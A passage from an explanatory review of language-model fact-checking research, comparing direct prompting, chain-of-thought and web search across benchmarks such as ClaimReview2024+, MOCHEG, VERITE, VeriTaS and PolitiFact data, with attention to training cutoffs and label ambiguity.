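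Search made a much larger difference than the choice of prompt, especially on recent claims. DEFAME beat the direct prompt by five to nine points on the older sets and by 34.5 points on ClaimReview2024+.

Without search, GPT-4o roughly matched the majority baseline on AVeriTeC and fell well below it on ClaimReview2024+. Its answers were still informative because it recognised some claims of every kind. With the direct prompt, its macro-F1, calculated from the answer counts in the February version, was 0.45 on AVeriTeC and 0.33 on ClaimReview2024+. Always answering "refuted" would score 0.19 and 0.15, respectively.

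### Undecided answers and wrong verdicts

A confusion matrix counts how often a model gave each answer to claims of each kind. The matrices that Braun and colleagues published in February 2025 separate two errors: answering NEI when fact-checkers had reached a verdict, and giving a wrong verdict. The table shows both as percentages of all claims.

| | Correct | Wrongly NEI | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
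| ClaimReview2024+, direct | 34.7 | 51.3 | 14.0 |
| ClaimReview2024+, chain-of-thought | 36.6 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
| AVeriTeC, direct | 61.4 | 16.2 | 22.4 |
| AVeriTeC, chain-of-thought | 60.6 | 17.2 | 22.2 |
| MOCHEG, direct | 53.5 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| MOCHEG, chain-of-thought | 49.6 | 39.2 | 11.1 |

With the direct prompt, most of GPT-4o's errors on ClaimReview2024+ were answers of "not enough information" (NEI). It gave that answer to 168 of the 300 claims, although only 21 have that label.

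GPT-4o gave a verdict on 132 claims and was right on 68% of them, while DEFAME gave a verdict on 272 and was right on 71%. The two groups of claims are not equally hard, since GPT-4o could skip claims it did not recognise. Still, DEFAME's tools seem mainly to have let the model answer far more claims with about the same reliability.

Asking for reasoning first made GPT-4o less cautious on this set. NEI answers fell from 168 to 100, while wrong verdicts rose from 42 to 96. (The chain-of-thought matrix covers 295 of the 300 claims.) The model used the label "misleading" 96 times, compared with about 20 times under the direct prompt, and 47 of the 96 were for claims that fact-checkers had refuted. The benchmark's definition of the label may have encouraged this, because it covers any claim that "requires additional context", which could describe almost any claim the model has little information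 about.

Calling a false claim misleading is a fairly mild error. If "refuted" and "misleading" count as a single label, chain-of-thought scores 56%, the direct prompt 41% and DEFAME 80%. Reasoning looks clearly better than the direct prompt here, at least in that one run, but always giving the combined label would score 63%. The reasoning prompt also led GPT-4o to reject 22 of the 89 true claims, twice as many as the direct prompt did.

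On MOCHEG, reasoning had the opposite effect. NEI answers rose from 602 to 1,029, and wrong verdicts fell by more than half. When GPT-4o gave a verdict on a claim that fact-checkers had supported or refuted, it was right 93% of the time with reasoning and 87% without. Accuracy still fell because the model gave far fewer verdicts.

Whether that is a loss depends on how heavily wrong verdicts are penalized. The squared-error scale of Rothermel and colleagues assigns an error of 1 to an undecided answer on a settled claim and an error of 4 to a flipped verdict. If every MOCHEG answer is treated as fully confident, the mean error is 0.56 for chain-of-thought, 0.65 for the direct prompt and 0.67 for DEFAME, which uses search. Chain-of-thought therefore has the lowest error of the three despite having the worst accuracy.

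DEFAME does badly on this measure partly because it gave verdicts on more than 80% of the claims labelled NEI. Some of those labels are out of date. For example, Snopes left unresolved the claim that a company is developing a chicken nugget grown in a laboratory from feathers, because nobody could tell when the nuggets would reach shops. Laboratory-grown meat has since gone on sale in parts of the world.

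Both kinds of error barely change on AVeriTeC. The same step-by-step instruction made GPT-4o less cautious on one dataset and more cautious on another, with little effect on AVeriTeC. The available labels may explain part of this difference, since MOCHEG has no intermediate label such as "misleading", which leaves NEI as the only option when the model is uncertain.

### The shooting of Robert Fico

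One claim from ClaimReview2024+ shows how reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict when the model lacks the deciding fact. The claim accompanies a picture and reads "Slovakian Prime Minister Robert Fico being dragged into a car after being shot." It is true. A gunman shot Fico in Handlová on 15 May 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff.

With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o wrote that there were "no credible news sources or reports" of such an incident, took this as a sign that the claim was false or misleading, and answered "refuted". DEFAME ran a reverse image search and a web search, and found the picture and reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera. Its geolocation tool wrongly suggested that the photograph came from Poland or the Czech Republic, but the system gave this little weight and answered "supported".

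GPT-4o's argument would have been good for a claim about a date before its training cutoff. The shooting of a prime minister produces thousands of news reports, so if a model trained on the news of the period recalls none, it is reasonable to conclude that no shooting happened. Suppose a model would recall 95% of such shootings before its cutoff, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. If the model recalls nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. For a claimed shooting after the cutoff, the model would recall nothing whether or not it happened, so the probability stays at 50%.

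GPT-4o wrongly assumed that because its training data contained no reports of the shooting, no reports existed. This is an argument from ignorance, and DEFAME's prompts for AVeriTeC include an instruction to avoid it. GPT-4o should have compared the date of the claim with its training cutoff and answered NEI. It could not have justified answering "supported", because nothing it had learned showed that the shooting had taken place.

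### What reasoning can add

Written reasoning comes from the same weights and prompt as the verdict, so it adds no new facts about the world. It can help a model connect facts it already holds or check each part of a claim separately. If the deciding fact is missing, reasoning can at best reveal the gap, but it may instead fill it with an argument from plausibility, as it did with Fico.

Chain-of-thought did slightly better on VERITE, possibly because the prompts include pictures. Some of the false pairs combine a caption with an unrelated picture, so the prompt contains part of the evidence needed to judge them. Describing the picture first may help the model detect a mismatch, or accept a fitting caption it would otherwise have rejected.

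The February counts point mainly to the second of these effects. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 178 of the 338 true pairs and accepted 42 of the 663 false pairs. With reasoning, it rejected 133 true pairs and accepted 70 false ones, so it judged 17 more pairs correctly overall. The gain looks larger in the paper's separate comparisons of true pairs with each kind of false pair, at 3.7 and 4.5 points, because about half of the pairs in those comparisons are true.

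Most of this change could come from a greater tendency to accept captions rather than a better ability to identify the true ones. The measure d′, from signal-detection theory, separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the tendency to say yes. On the VERITE counts, d′ is 1.46 for the direct prompt, 1.52 for chain-of-thought and 1.92 for DEFAME. By this measure, reasoning hardly improved GPT-4o's ability to tell true pairs from false ones, and search improved it more.

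Errors in the labels make such a small gain even more doubtful. The team examined 20 VERITE pairs that DEFAME had apparently got wrong and concluded that three of the labels were mistaken. One photograph is labeled as not showing the 2019 "Area 51 Raid" in Nevada, but it appears to show the event, according to news reports that use the same picture.

Even when the system had evidence, a separate reasoning step improved accuracy only modestly. Braun and colleagues removed the stage in which DEFAME discusses the evidence step by step, so that it went straight from search results to judgement. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on ClaimReview2024+, 1.8 on MOCHEG and 0.1 on VERITE. This version still did some reasoning, because the judgement prompt asked for a short summary and a paragraph of argument before the label. Removing web search lowered accuracy far more, by 10.0 points on ClaimReview2024+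 and 17.2 on MOCHEG.

Although chain-of-thought prompting is popular, few closed-book studies compare prompts with and without it. Wang, Rangapur and colleagues, for example, tested several reasoning prompts on their multi-step claims, but only with the evidence supplied.

### Reasoning first with GPT-4V

Geng and colleagues did make a closed-book comparison, by reversing the order of their prompt so that GPT-4V gave its reasoning before its prediction. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for prediction first and the figure after it is for reasoning first. In "uncertain" replies, the model wrote that it could not confirm or verify the claim. In "committed" replies, it called the claim plainly true or false.

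| | Fauxtography | COSMOS | MOCHEG | Post-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain replies | 29 → 72 | 83 → 109 | 37 → 54 | 26 → 38 |
| Accuracy of committed replies (%) | 81.9 → 80.7 | 86.2 → 79.8 | 87.2 → 83.7 | 79.6 → 80.1 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 82.1 → 63.8 | 80.0 → 70.0 | 83.5 → 77.8 | 73.7 → 72.6 |

GPT-4V expressed uncertainty more often on all four sets. The increase was moderate on Post-4V, the claims from after its release. Geng and colleagues describe it in the text as a rise from 10 to 38, but 10 is the figure for the test without pictures, and their main results list 26 uncertain replies.

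About half of the 18-point fall on Fauxtography comes from the scoring, because overall accuracy also credits correct labels in uncertain replies. With the prediction first, about 289 committed replies were right, and about 39 more correct answers came from replies that were uncertain or broke the required format. With the reasoning first, about 255 committed replies were right, and none of the 84 other replies earned credit. On COSMOS and Post-4V, many uncertain or misformatted replies still counted as correct with the reasoning first.

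The other half of the fall is a real loss of correct answers. GPT-4V gave 37 fewer committed replies on Fauxtography and 34 fewer correct ones. The accuracy of its remaining verdicts stayed about the same on Fauxtography and Post-4V and fell on the other two sets, which suggests that the verdicts it withheld were not mainly ones it would have got wrong. GPT-4o also withheld more verdicts on MOCHEG, but the ones it still gave there became more reliable.

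The order had a different effect on LLaVA-7B, the small open model that had answered True to almost everything. When asked to reason first, it answered True to 237 of the 400 Fauxtography claims, down from 337, and its overall accuracy rose by four to twelve points on the four sets. This lifted it clearly above the majority baseline only on COSMOS, where it reached 60.1%. The accuracy of LLaVA-13B, which had a weaker lean to begin with, changed by less than two points on three of the sets and rose by about four on Post-4V.

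### How readers rated the explanations

Reasoning first might still be worthwhile if it gave readers a better explanation. Braun and colleagues tested this by asking people with a university degree to rate fact-checking reports from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the report was logical and free of contradictions) and completeness (whether its evidence was enough to derive the verdict). They collected 185 ratings on 36 claims from AVeriTeC, MOCHEG and VERITE, and reformatted GPT-4o's chain-of-thought answers to look like DEFAME's reports.

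The raters found no significant difference in coherence, but they rated DEFAME's reports as much more complete. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred million times. Only 31 ratings were for GPT-4o's own explanations, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in coherence. The completeness result was nearly inevitable, because a model with no sources has little evidence to include. Since none of the claims came from ClaimReview2024+, the ratings do not show how readers would judge explanations of events that GPT-4o had never encountered.

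In one example from the study, GPT-4o gave a coherent but incomplete explanation for a correct verdict. The claim was that a photograph showed a riot policeman with his boot on a protester's shoulder during the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto. DEFAME and GPT-4o both correctly labelled the claim as supported. DEFAME's report linked to the Toronto Star and other outlets that had carried the picture. GPT-4o explained that the picture showed what the caption described and that its tense atmosphere matched the protests in Toronto. Like GPT-4V's answer about the Montana fire, this explanation would also fit a similar picture from somewhere else.

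## Newer models on claims from before and after their training cutoff

Braun and colleagues tested only 300 recent claims, all in English. VeriTaS, a benchmark by Rothermel and colleagues, is much larger and spans six years, so it can show how the same model does on claims from before and after its training cutoff. The first version appeared in January 2026 with 24,000 claims, of which 29% came with images and 19% with video. The July 2026 version has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026.

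### From fact-check to test claim

The team plans to add claims from new quarters regularly until at least the end of 2028, so they automated the whole process. It has seven stages and relies mostly on language models. The figures below are from the first run, which started with about 371,000 ClaimReview entries.

After collecting the entries, the program removes publishers that belong to neither of the two professional networks, which eliminates about 55,000 reviews. It then downloads the full articles, because ClaimReview entries include a rating but no reasons. In the fourth stage, it looks for the original post, picture or video. Only 13% of the entries include its address, so for the rest a language model searches the article for links, including links to archived copies. The program drops the many reviews for which it cannot download any original material, leaving about 80,000.

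In the fifth stage, a model rewrites each claim in its original language as a short statement that makes sense on its own, and attaches up to four images or videos. Other models then discard claims that give away the verdict, refer to a missing picture or are longer than 70 words. About 43,000 of 59,000 claims passed.

The sixth stage turns the fact-checkers' verdict into scores from −1 to +1. Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) read the fact-checking article and answer up to four questions:

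1. Is each picture or video authentic?
2. Does the claim present it in its true context?
3. Is the text true?
4. Does the claim leave out context that would change the reader's impression?

The models choose from seven evenly spaced grades. The program averages their answers, but drops the claim if the answers differ by more than 1. The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the scores on the last three questions. Authenticity doesn't count towards integrity, so a claim that correctly describes an AI-generated picture can be rated true.

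The photograph that supposedly shows Varnholm's railway station under water would score +1 for authenticity and −1 for context if it were a genuine picture of another town. The overall score would then be −1, and the assessment would stop without considering the text. "False" in the results below therefore includes out-of-context and misleading claims as well as plainly untrue ones.

The last stage balances true and false claims. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the reasons for the verdict to rewrite a false claim as a correct one, keeping the same picture. For the flooded station, the new claim would name the right town and year. Another model checks that the text fits the picture and is something people might share, and the new claim goes through the sixth stage again. If it scores above 1/3, it replaces the original. About 27,000 rewrites produced 13,000 usable claims. The final selection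 has equal numbers of true and false claims in every quarter. Only 94 of the 25,000 claims are labelled NEI, so "don't know" is almost never the right answer.

Human annotators agreed with the automated overall label (true, false or NEI) on 97.5% of 204 claims. One remaining concern is that GPT-5.2 was evaluated on a test it had helped write. To see how much the choice of model mattered, the team regenerated 689 claims with Google's models instead of OpenAI's. The new claims made the same core assertions, and the overall scores hardly changed. However, the same four-model panel assigned the scores both times, so the comparison tests how the choice of model affects the writing of the claims more than how it affects the scoring.

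### Accurate models with large errors

In the updated paper, Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models without search on the 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026. The table shows three models' results on these claims and on a sample of 100 claims from each quarter since 2020. Accuracy is in percent, with three possible verdicts (true, false and NEI).

| | Accuracy, early 2026 | Squared error, early 2026 | Accuracy, all quarters | Squared error, all quarters |
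|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 0.636 | 90.3 | 0.309 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 0.453 | 76.0 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 0.701 | 56.3 | 0.520 |

On the 2026 claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the three models by almost 20 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest squared error. The rankings differ because a confident flipped verdict adds 4 to the squared error, while "don't know" adds only 1. The scores imply an average squared error of about 3 on the claims Gemini missed, so most of its misses were confident flips. For Opus and GPT-5.2, the average was between 1.0 and 1.2, about the same as answering "don't know".

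GPT-5.2 was undecided far more often. Its accuracy was below the 50% it would have reached by calling every claim false, though doing so would have produced a squared error of 2. Some of its answers may also have had the right sign but been too close to zero to count as correct. On the sample from all quarters, GPT-5.2 chose the exact grade, out of seven, for 21.4% of claims, compared with 41.0% for Opus and 70.3% for Gemini.

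Gemini's confidence helped its scores on the older claims. On the sample from all quarters, which mostly predates the models' cutoffs, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest squared error of the three models. On the 2026 claims, it missed about twice as large a share, and its average squared error per miss was just as high. Opus also missed more of the 2026 claims, but its average squared error per miss fell, so it seems to have answered less confidently where it had less information.

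### The lean towards "false"

Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the 2026 claims were almost all on true claims, where its squared error was 1.210, compared with 0.049 on false ones. It would have done better on the true claims by answering "don't know" every time.

If every error was a fully confident wrong verdict, these figures mean that Gemini rejected about 30% of the true claims and accepted about 1% of the false ones. Its "true" verdicts would then be right 98% of the time and its "false" verdicts 77% of the time. The 77% is barely above the 75% accuracy at which a confident answer starts to score better than "don't know" on this scale.

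These percentages also depend on the even split between true and false claims. If a reader asked about ordinary news reports, of which only one in ten was false, and Gemini made errors at the same rates, about three quarters of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. If the reader were instead sorting rumours that are nearly all false, Gemini's tendency to answer "false" would cause few errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar lean towards judging claims false on EviScene, where it refuted nearly everything, but not all models share this lean. On XFacta, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted real posts more readily than it caught fake ones. Older models have shown the lean too, as Quelle and Bovet found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised false political statements more reliably than true ones.

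The rewritten claims may be responsible. Only 147 true claims in VeriTaS are originals, and the rest, about 99%, are false claims rewritten to be true. A rewritten claim keeps the topic of the false one and often its picture, so a model might reject it too if it associates the picture with a hoax or rates the whole story as implausible.

Rothermel and colleagues made a comparison to check rewritten claims for a recognisable style, and it is also relevant to this question. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by squared error.

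| | Original true claims (147) | Rewritten true claims (300) | Original false claims (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4 / 0.577 | 66.3 / 0.460 | 82.0 / 0.189 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4 / 0.264 | 83.7 / 0.270 | 74.7 / 0.349 |

Both models were about five points less accurate on the rewritten claims, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. By squared error, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on them and Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. The team found no strong evidence of a stylistic shortcut, but they say a model trained or prompted to look for one might find it. They also acknowledge that some rewritten claims are wordy or unnatural.

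The comparison shows no sign that rewriting creates a lean nearly as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.2 leaned towards "false" on the original true claims as well, while Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaned slightly towards "true". But the paper does not report the dates of these claims or whether the models could search. GPT-5.2's accuracy here is much closer to its accuracy on the sample from all quarters with search (76.1%) than without (56.3%). The test may therefore provide little evidence about closed-book verdicts on new claims, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's lean appeared.

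### What search adds

The team also gave each model a search tool, which it could use up to five times per claim. The tool removed any page published on or after the date of the claim, so that the models could not find the fact-check itself. It supplied the full page for the first three remaining results when possible.

On the claims from early 2026, search reduced Opus 4.6's squared error from 0.453 to 0.183 but did not reduce GPT-4o's. The next table shows all eight models' scores on the sample from all quarters, without search before each arrow and with search after it.

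| | Accuracy (%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 → 88.5 | 0.309 → 0.234 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 → 94.1 | 0.334 → 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 72.6 | 0.363 → 0.305 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.3 → 76.1 | 0.520 → 0.325 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 82.2 → 89.2 | 0.525 → 0.265 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 65.7 | 0.565 → 0.609 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 74.4 → 85.9 | 0.600 → 0.267 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 → 59.2 | 0.735 → 0.641 |

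Search lowered the squared error of every model except GPT-4o. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, roughly halved theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 became slightly less accurate but still improved on squared error, which suggests that the pages they found made their doubtful verdicts less confident. None of the eight models reached a squared error of 0.1, which Rothermel and colleagues regard as good and which equals one flipped verdict in 40 otherwise perfect answers.

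On claims from the last quarter of 2025, which the team used in the January version, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.9% to 64.2% but left its squared error at 0.65. The model must have given many more verdicts, some right and some badly wrong, whose effects on the error cancelled out. Llama 4 Maverick gained eight points of accuracy in the same test, but its error rose from 0.97 to 1.04, which is slightly worse than answering "don't know" to everything.

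As expected, Opus gained more from search on the 2026 claims than on the mixed sample, since it had less information about them. A more surprising result is that its error with search was lower on the new claims (0.183) than on the mixed sample (0.305). The date filter may be the reason. A 2026 search for a rumour from 2021 will return many pages written after the rumour, and the tool discards all of them.

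### The rise in error after the cutoff

To measure the effect of the cutoff, Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search, sorted the sampled claims by date, and plotted each model's average squared error over 200 claims at a time, about half a year of claims. In the January version, error rose after the cutoff for all six models tested, from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 on average. Gemini 3 Pro's error rose from below 0.4 to above 0.6. In the updated version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7.

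Chance could shift an average over 200 claims by about 0.1 in either direction, so the exact height of the curve after the cutoff is uncertain. On the full 1,000 claims from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.636, a little below the curve but still about twice the level before the cutoff.

A growing share of claims over these years also came with video, which might be harder to judge. In the January test, only Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash processed the videos themselves, while the other four models received five still frames from each. To check whether video explained the rise in error after the cutoff, the team plotted text-only claims separately. Error on these claims rose too, so the growing share of video cannot be the whole cause. This result is also evidence against explanations based on other changes in the images, such as the increase in AI-generated media, which by late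 2025 featured in more than a quarter of the fact-checked claims the team collected.

Even in text-only claims, subjects and wording could have changed over time. But if new claims had become harder, all the models would probably have gotten worse at about the same time. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025, and the team reports a rise after each model's cutoff. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, because the sample contains only about 230 claims from after August 2025.

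Quelle and Bovet's earlier study found no sudden fall in accuracy after September 2021, but it was less likely to detect one. Its 3,000 PolitiFact claims covered 2007 to 2022, or about 200 a year on average, so little more than a year of claims came from after the cutoff. With so few claims, a fall of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The study also plotted accuracy as a yearly average, which would spread a sudden drop over many months.

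Quelle and Bovet found that accuracy rose slightly for more recent claims, even without search. Memorization alone doesn't easily explain this, since older claims had had more time to enter the training data. They suggest that later training on human feedback may have contributed, and that the truth about some statements may have changed after PolitiFact's ruling, which would make correct answers look wrong on older claims.

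### Knowledge or remembered verdicts

Rothermel and colleagues take the rise as strong evidence that models have partly stored the claims and verdicts themselves. But not knowing about new events would produce the same curve, even in a model that had seen no fact-checks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall error was about 0.3 before the cutoff. Half of the claims are true, so its error on true claims was at most about 0.6. In early 2026, its error on true claims was 1.210, at least twice as high, while its error on false claims was only 0.049. Nearly all of the deterioration therefore came from true claims that Gemini failed to recognise.

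Other studies found much the same. GPT-4o caught about 90% of fake posts on both XFacta and an older dataset, but its accuracy on real posts was far lower on XFacta. According to the summary in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found that performance declined after the cutoff only for real claims.

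This does not rule out that the models relied on remembered verdicts. Most published fact-checks debunk something, so a model that depended on them might be expected to struggle with new falsehoods, for which it has no debunking to recall, but a model that leans towards "false" gets those claims right without recalling anything. The team also based the rewritten true claims on the fact-checkers' articles, so a model that had seen an article in training could use it to confirm the corrected claim as well as to reject the original. Accuracy on true claims could therefore fall after the cutoff whether or not the models had relied on remembered fact-checks.

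A cleaner test would use claims about events before the cutoff that fact-checkers examined only after it, so that a model could know the facts but not the ruling. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* found claims of roughly this kind among 901 English claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022, and the BBC reported it at the time. Another concerned a 1986 American law on emergency medical care.

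Some new claims could be judged from older facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so he would be too young to serve. That does not rule out an announcement, but the fact-checkers used the same argument.

To estimate how common such claims are, the team asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from its text alone. GPT-4o mini extracted the statements of evidence from the generated article and the real one. A program then paired the statements to maximize their total similarity and divided that total by the number of statements in the real article. The team used three measures of similarity, one based on shared words and two on meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated, meaning that the model may already have held the main evidence, if its scores passed the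 threshold on all three.

Between 17% (GPT-5.2) and 29% (Qwen 3.5) of the claims met this standard. The paper's definition of contamination includes ordinary knowledge of the facts, so a flagged claim does not necessarily involve a leaked verdict. Still, the result shows that checking a claim dated after a model's cutoff does not reliably require the model to find new evidence.

The percentages are rough, because the two measures of meaning agreed with human judgements 76% and 82% of the time on a sample of 180 claims. GPT-4o mini's training data end almost two years before GPT-5.2's, so the older model should know less about late 2025, yet the method flagged 23% of claims for GPT-4o mini and only 17% for GPT-5.2. Part of the score probably reflects how a model writes, or how easily it can guess what a fact-checker would mention. Qwen's developers have not published its cutoff, so it may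 have seen some of the material from late 2025.

The team then ran the same models inside DEFAME, with web search. All six did better on the claims flagged for them than on the rest. The largest difference in macro-F1 was 11.3 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, while the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. Because both groups of claims come from the same three months, changes in the news over time cannot explain the gap. But flagged claims could also be easier to check by search, since facts that many sources reported are likely to be in a model's training data and are also easy to find on the web. Some of the advantage might therefore remain even for a model with no stored knowledge.

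These findings mean that the measured effect of the cutoff on closed-book verification combines results from two groups of claims. Models can still check some claims from after the cutoff using older facts, which raises their average score. Accuracy probably falls further than that average suggests on claims that depend on new events. VeriTaS does not separate the two groups.

### Models released since early 2026

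The latest published VeriTaS results are for the first quarter of 2026, so they leave out models released later in the year. As newer models train on data from 2026, claims from that quarter will no longer come from after their training cutoffs.

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a company with its own fact-checking platform, used newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Five systems rated 1,000 recent user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from true to false. Their verdicts were not unanimous on 63% of the claims. At least one of the systems could search the web, so this was not a closed-book test.

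The study measured disagreement rather than accuracy, so the 63% figure may not mean that the systems were often wrong. If each system independently chose the right verdict out of five 82% of the time, all five would be right together on only 37% of claims. One system choosing "mostly true" where the others chose "true" would count as disagreement. But when verdicts on a claim differ, at most one can be exactly right, so Lenz's result does rule out near-perfect accuracy for all five systems.

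## Political claims, reasoning models and web search

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale, so a model that can usually tell true claims from false ones may still get the exact rating wrong. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce these ratings, first without help and then with summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

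The team collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024 and kept 24,611 claims after cleaning. The scores below are for a sample of 6,137 claims that every model answered. The models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, date from 2024 and early 2025, so all now have successors.

Each model received the claim, the name of the person or source behind it, and definitions of the labels, which amount to the following:

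1. True: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
2. Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
3. Half True: partly accurate, but missing important details or taken out of context.
4. Mostly False: has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression.
5. False: not accurate.
6. Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous.

The team added "not enough information" as a seventh option. PolitiFact never gives that rating, so choosing it counted as an error. The most common rating was False, with 1,931 claims. A model that always answered False would have an accuracy of 31% and a macro-F1 of 0.08.

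The table gives macro-F1 for most of the models, without the summaries and with six of them in the prompt.

| | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | 0.90 |
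| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| **Models with web search** | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without search or summaries, every model did poorly. GPT-4o labeled 27% of the claims correctly. Always answering False would have been more accurate, but GPT-4o's macro-F1 was three times as high as that baseline's.

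These scores also limit how much data leakage could have helped. PolitiFact's archive is public and most of the claims were years old, so many of the ratings were probably in the models' training data. But GPT-4o got at most 27% of the claims right, so it cannot have correctly recalled and used the ratings for more than that share.

### Trained reasoning

A reasoning model is trained to reason before it answers, so it needs no chain-of-thought prompt. The developer has it attempt many problems, typically in mathematics and programming, and reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The trained model often reasons at length and may go back to correct itself.

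DeVerna and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a standard one from the same company. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini scored 0.01 higher than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average gain across all four reasoning models was 0.04. Stanford's account of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, gives it as 0.06, which is the average for only the three that improved.

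The two DeepSeek models give the cleanest comparison because the company built both on the same base. o1's accuracy was 42% and GPT-4o's was 27%, a difference far too large to be chance with more than 6,000 claims. But this result is harder to interpret because o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. The paper's phrase "minimal benefits" is fair as an average but understates o1's improvement, though even o1 gave the wrong label more often than the right one.

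### Search that finds the verdict

Web search helped OpenAI's models and slightly hurt Google's. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.76, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.32 to 0.27. With search switched on, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have made little use of the search results or not searched at all.

In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o Search linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Braun et al. and Rothermel et al. had filtered such pages out of their search results, but DeVerna et al. used the search tools as the companies supplied them. Unfiltered search is realistic for someone checking an old claim, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well the model would check new ones.

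GPT-4o Search's gain probably does not come entirely from finding the matching PolitiFact article. The model was right on 77% of the claims. Even if it was right every time it linked to the matching article, it must have been right on about 57% of the remaining claims, roughly twice GPT-4o's accuracy without search. Some of those answers may still have come from a PolitiFact article that the model read but did not cite, or from another fact-checking site.

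### Half True or Mostly False

One claim in the study came from Mike Pence, the former US vice president, who said that American abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea than with Western nations in Europe". PolitiFact rated it Mostly False.

Pence's claim has some truth in it. When he made it, *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion in the United States until a fetus could survive outside the womb, at about 24 weeks. France, Germany and Italy generally limited abortion on request to about 12 weeks. But those countries also allowed later abortions on medical grounds, and Britain allowed abortion up to 24 weeks on grounds that doctors interpreted broadly. Several American states had also made abortion hard to obtain at any stage.

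The claim is Half True if those omissions are "important details" and Mostly False if they are "critical facts" that would change the impression. A model could output every fact in the last paragraph correctly and still assign the wrong label, because the label depends on how much weight to give the omissions. At PolitiFact, a panel of editors settles such questions.

*Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on detecting half-truths, uses the example of a television advertisement that accused Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, of cutting education "to pay for" tax breaks for big corporations. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True. A checker could confirm both the cuts and the tax breaks but would still have to decide whether the cuts had funded the tax breaks.

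These middle ratings have long been difficult for language models. *FactLLaMA* (2023) tested a model trained for fact-checking on LIAR, a set of PolitiFact claims. The model did best on True and Pants on Fire and struggled with Mostly True, Half True and "barely true", PolitiFact's older name for Mostly False. GPT-4 also scored very low on LIAR's six labels in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), possibly because the ratings themselves are inconsistent.

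DeVerna and colleagues report scores for each label only for their best and worst set-ups. The worst, Llama 3.2 3B without summaries, labelled about 70% of all claims Mostly False. The best, GPT-4o Search with summaries, had little trouble with the middle labels, since the summaries included PolitiFact's ratings. It missed 36% of the Pants on Fire claims and labelled at least about half of those False. The two labels differ in whether the false claim is also ridiculous, which is again a matter of editorial judgement.

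### Merging the labels

Macro-F1 on six labels counts all errors equally, whether a True claim is labeled Mostly True or Pants on Fire. Suppose a model rated every claim one label too harshly, except Pants on Fire claims, which it got right because there is no harsher label. Its accuracy on these 6,137 claims would be 13%. If the top three labels counted as "true" and the bottom three as "false", the same answers would be 85% accurate, because only the Half True claims would be misclassified.

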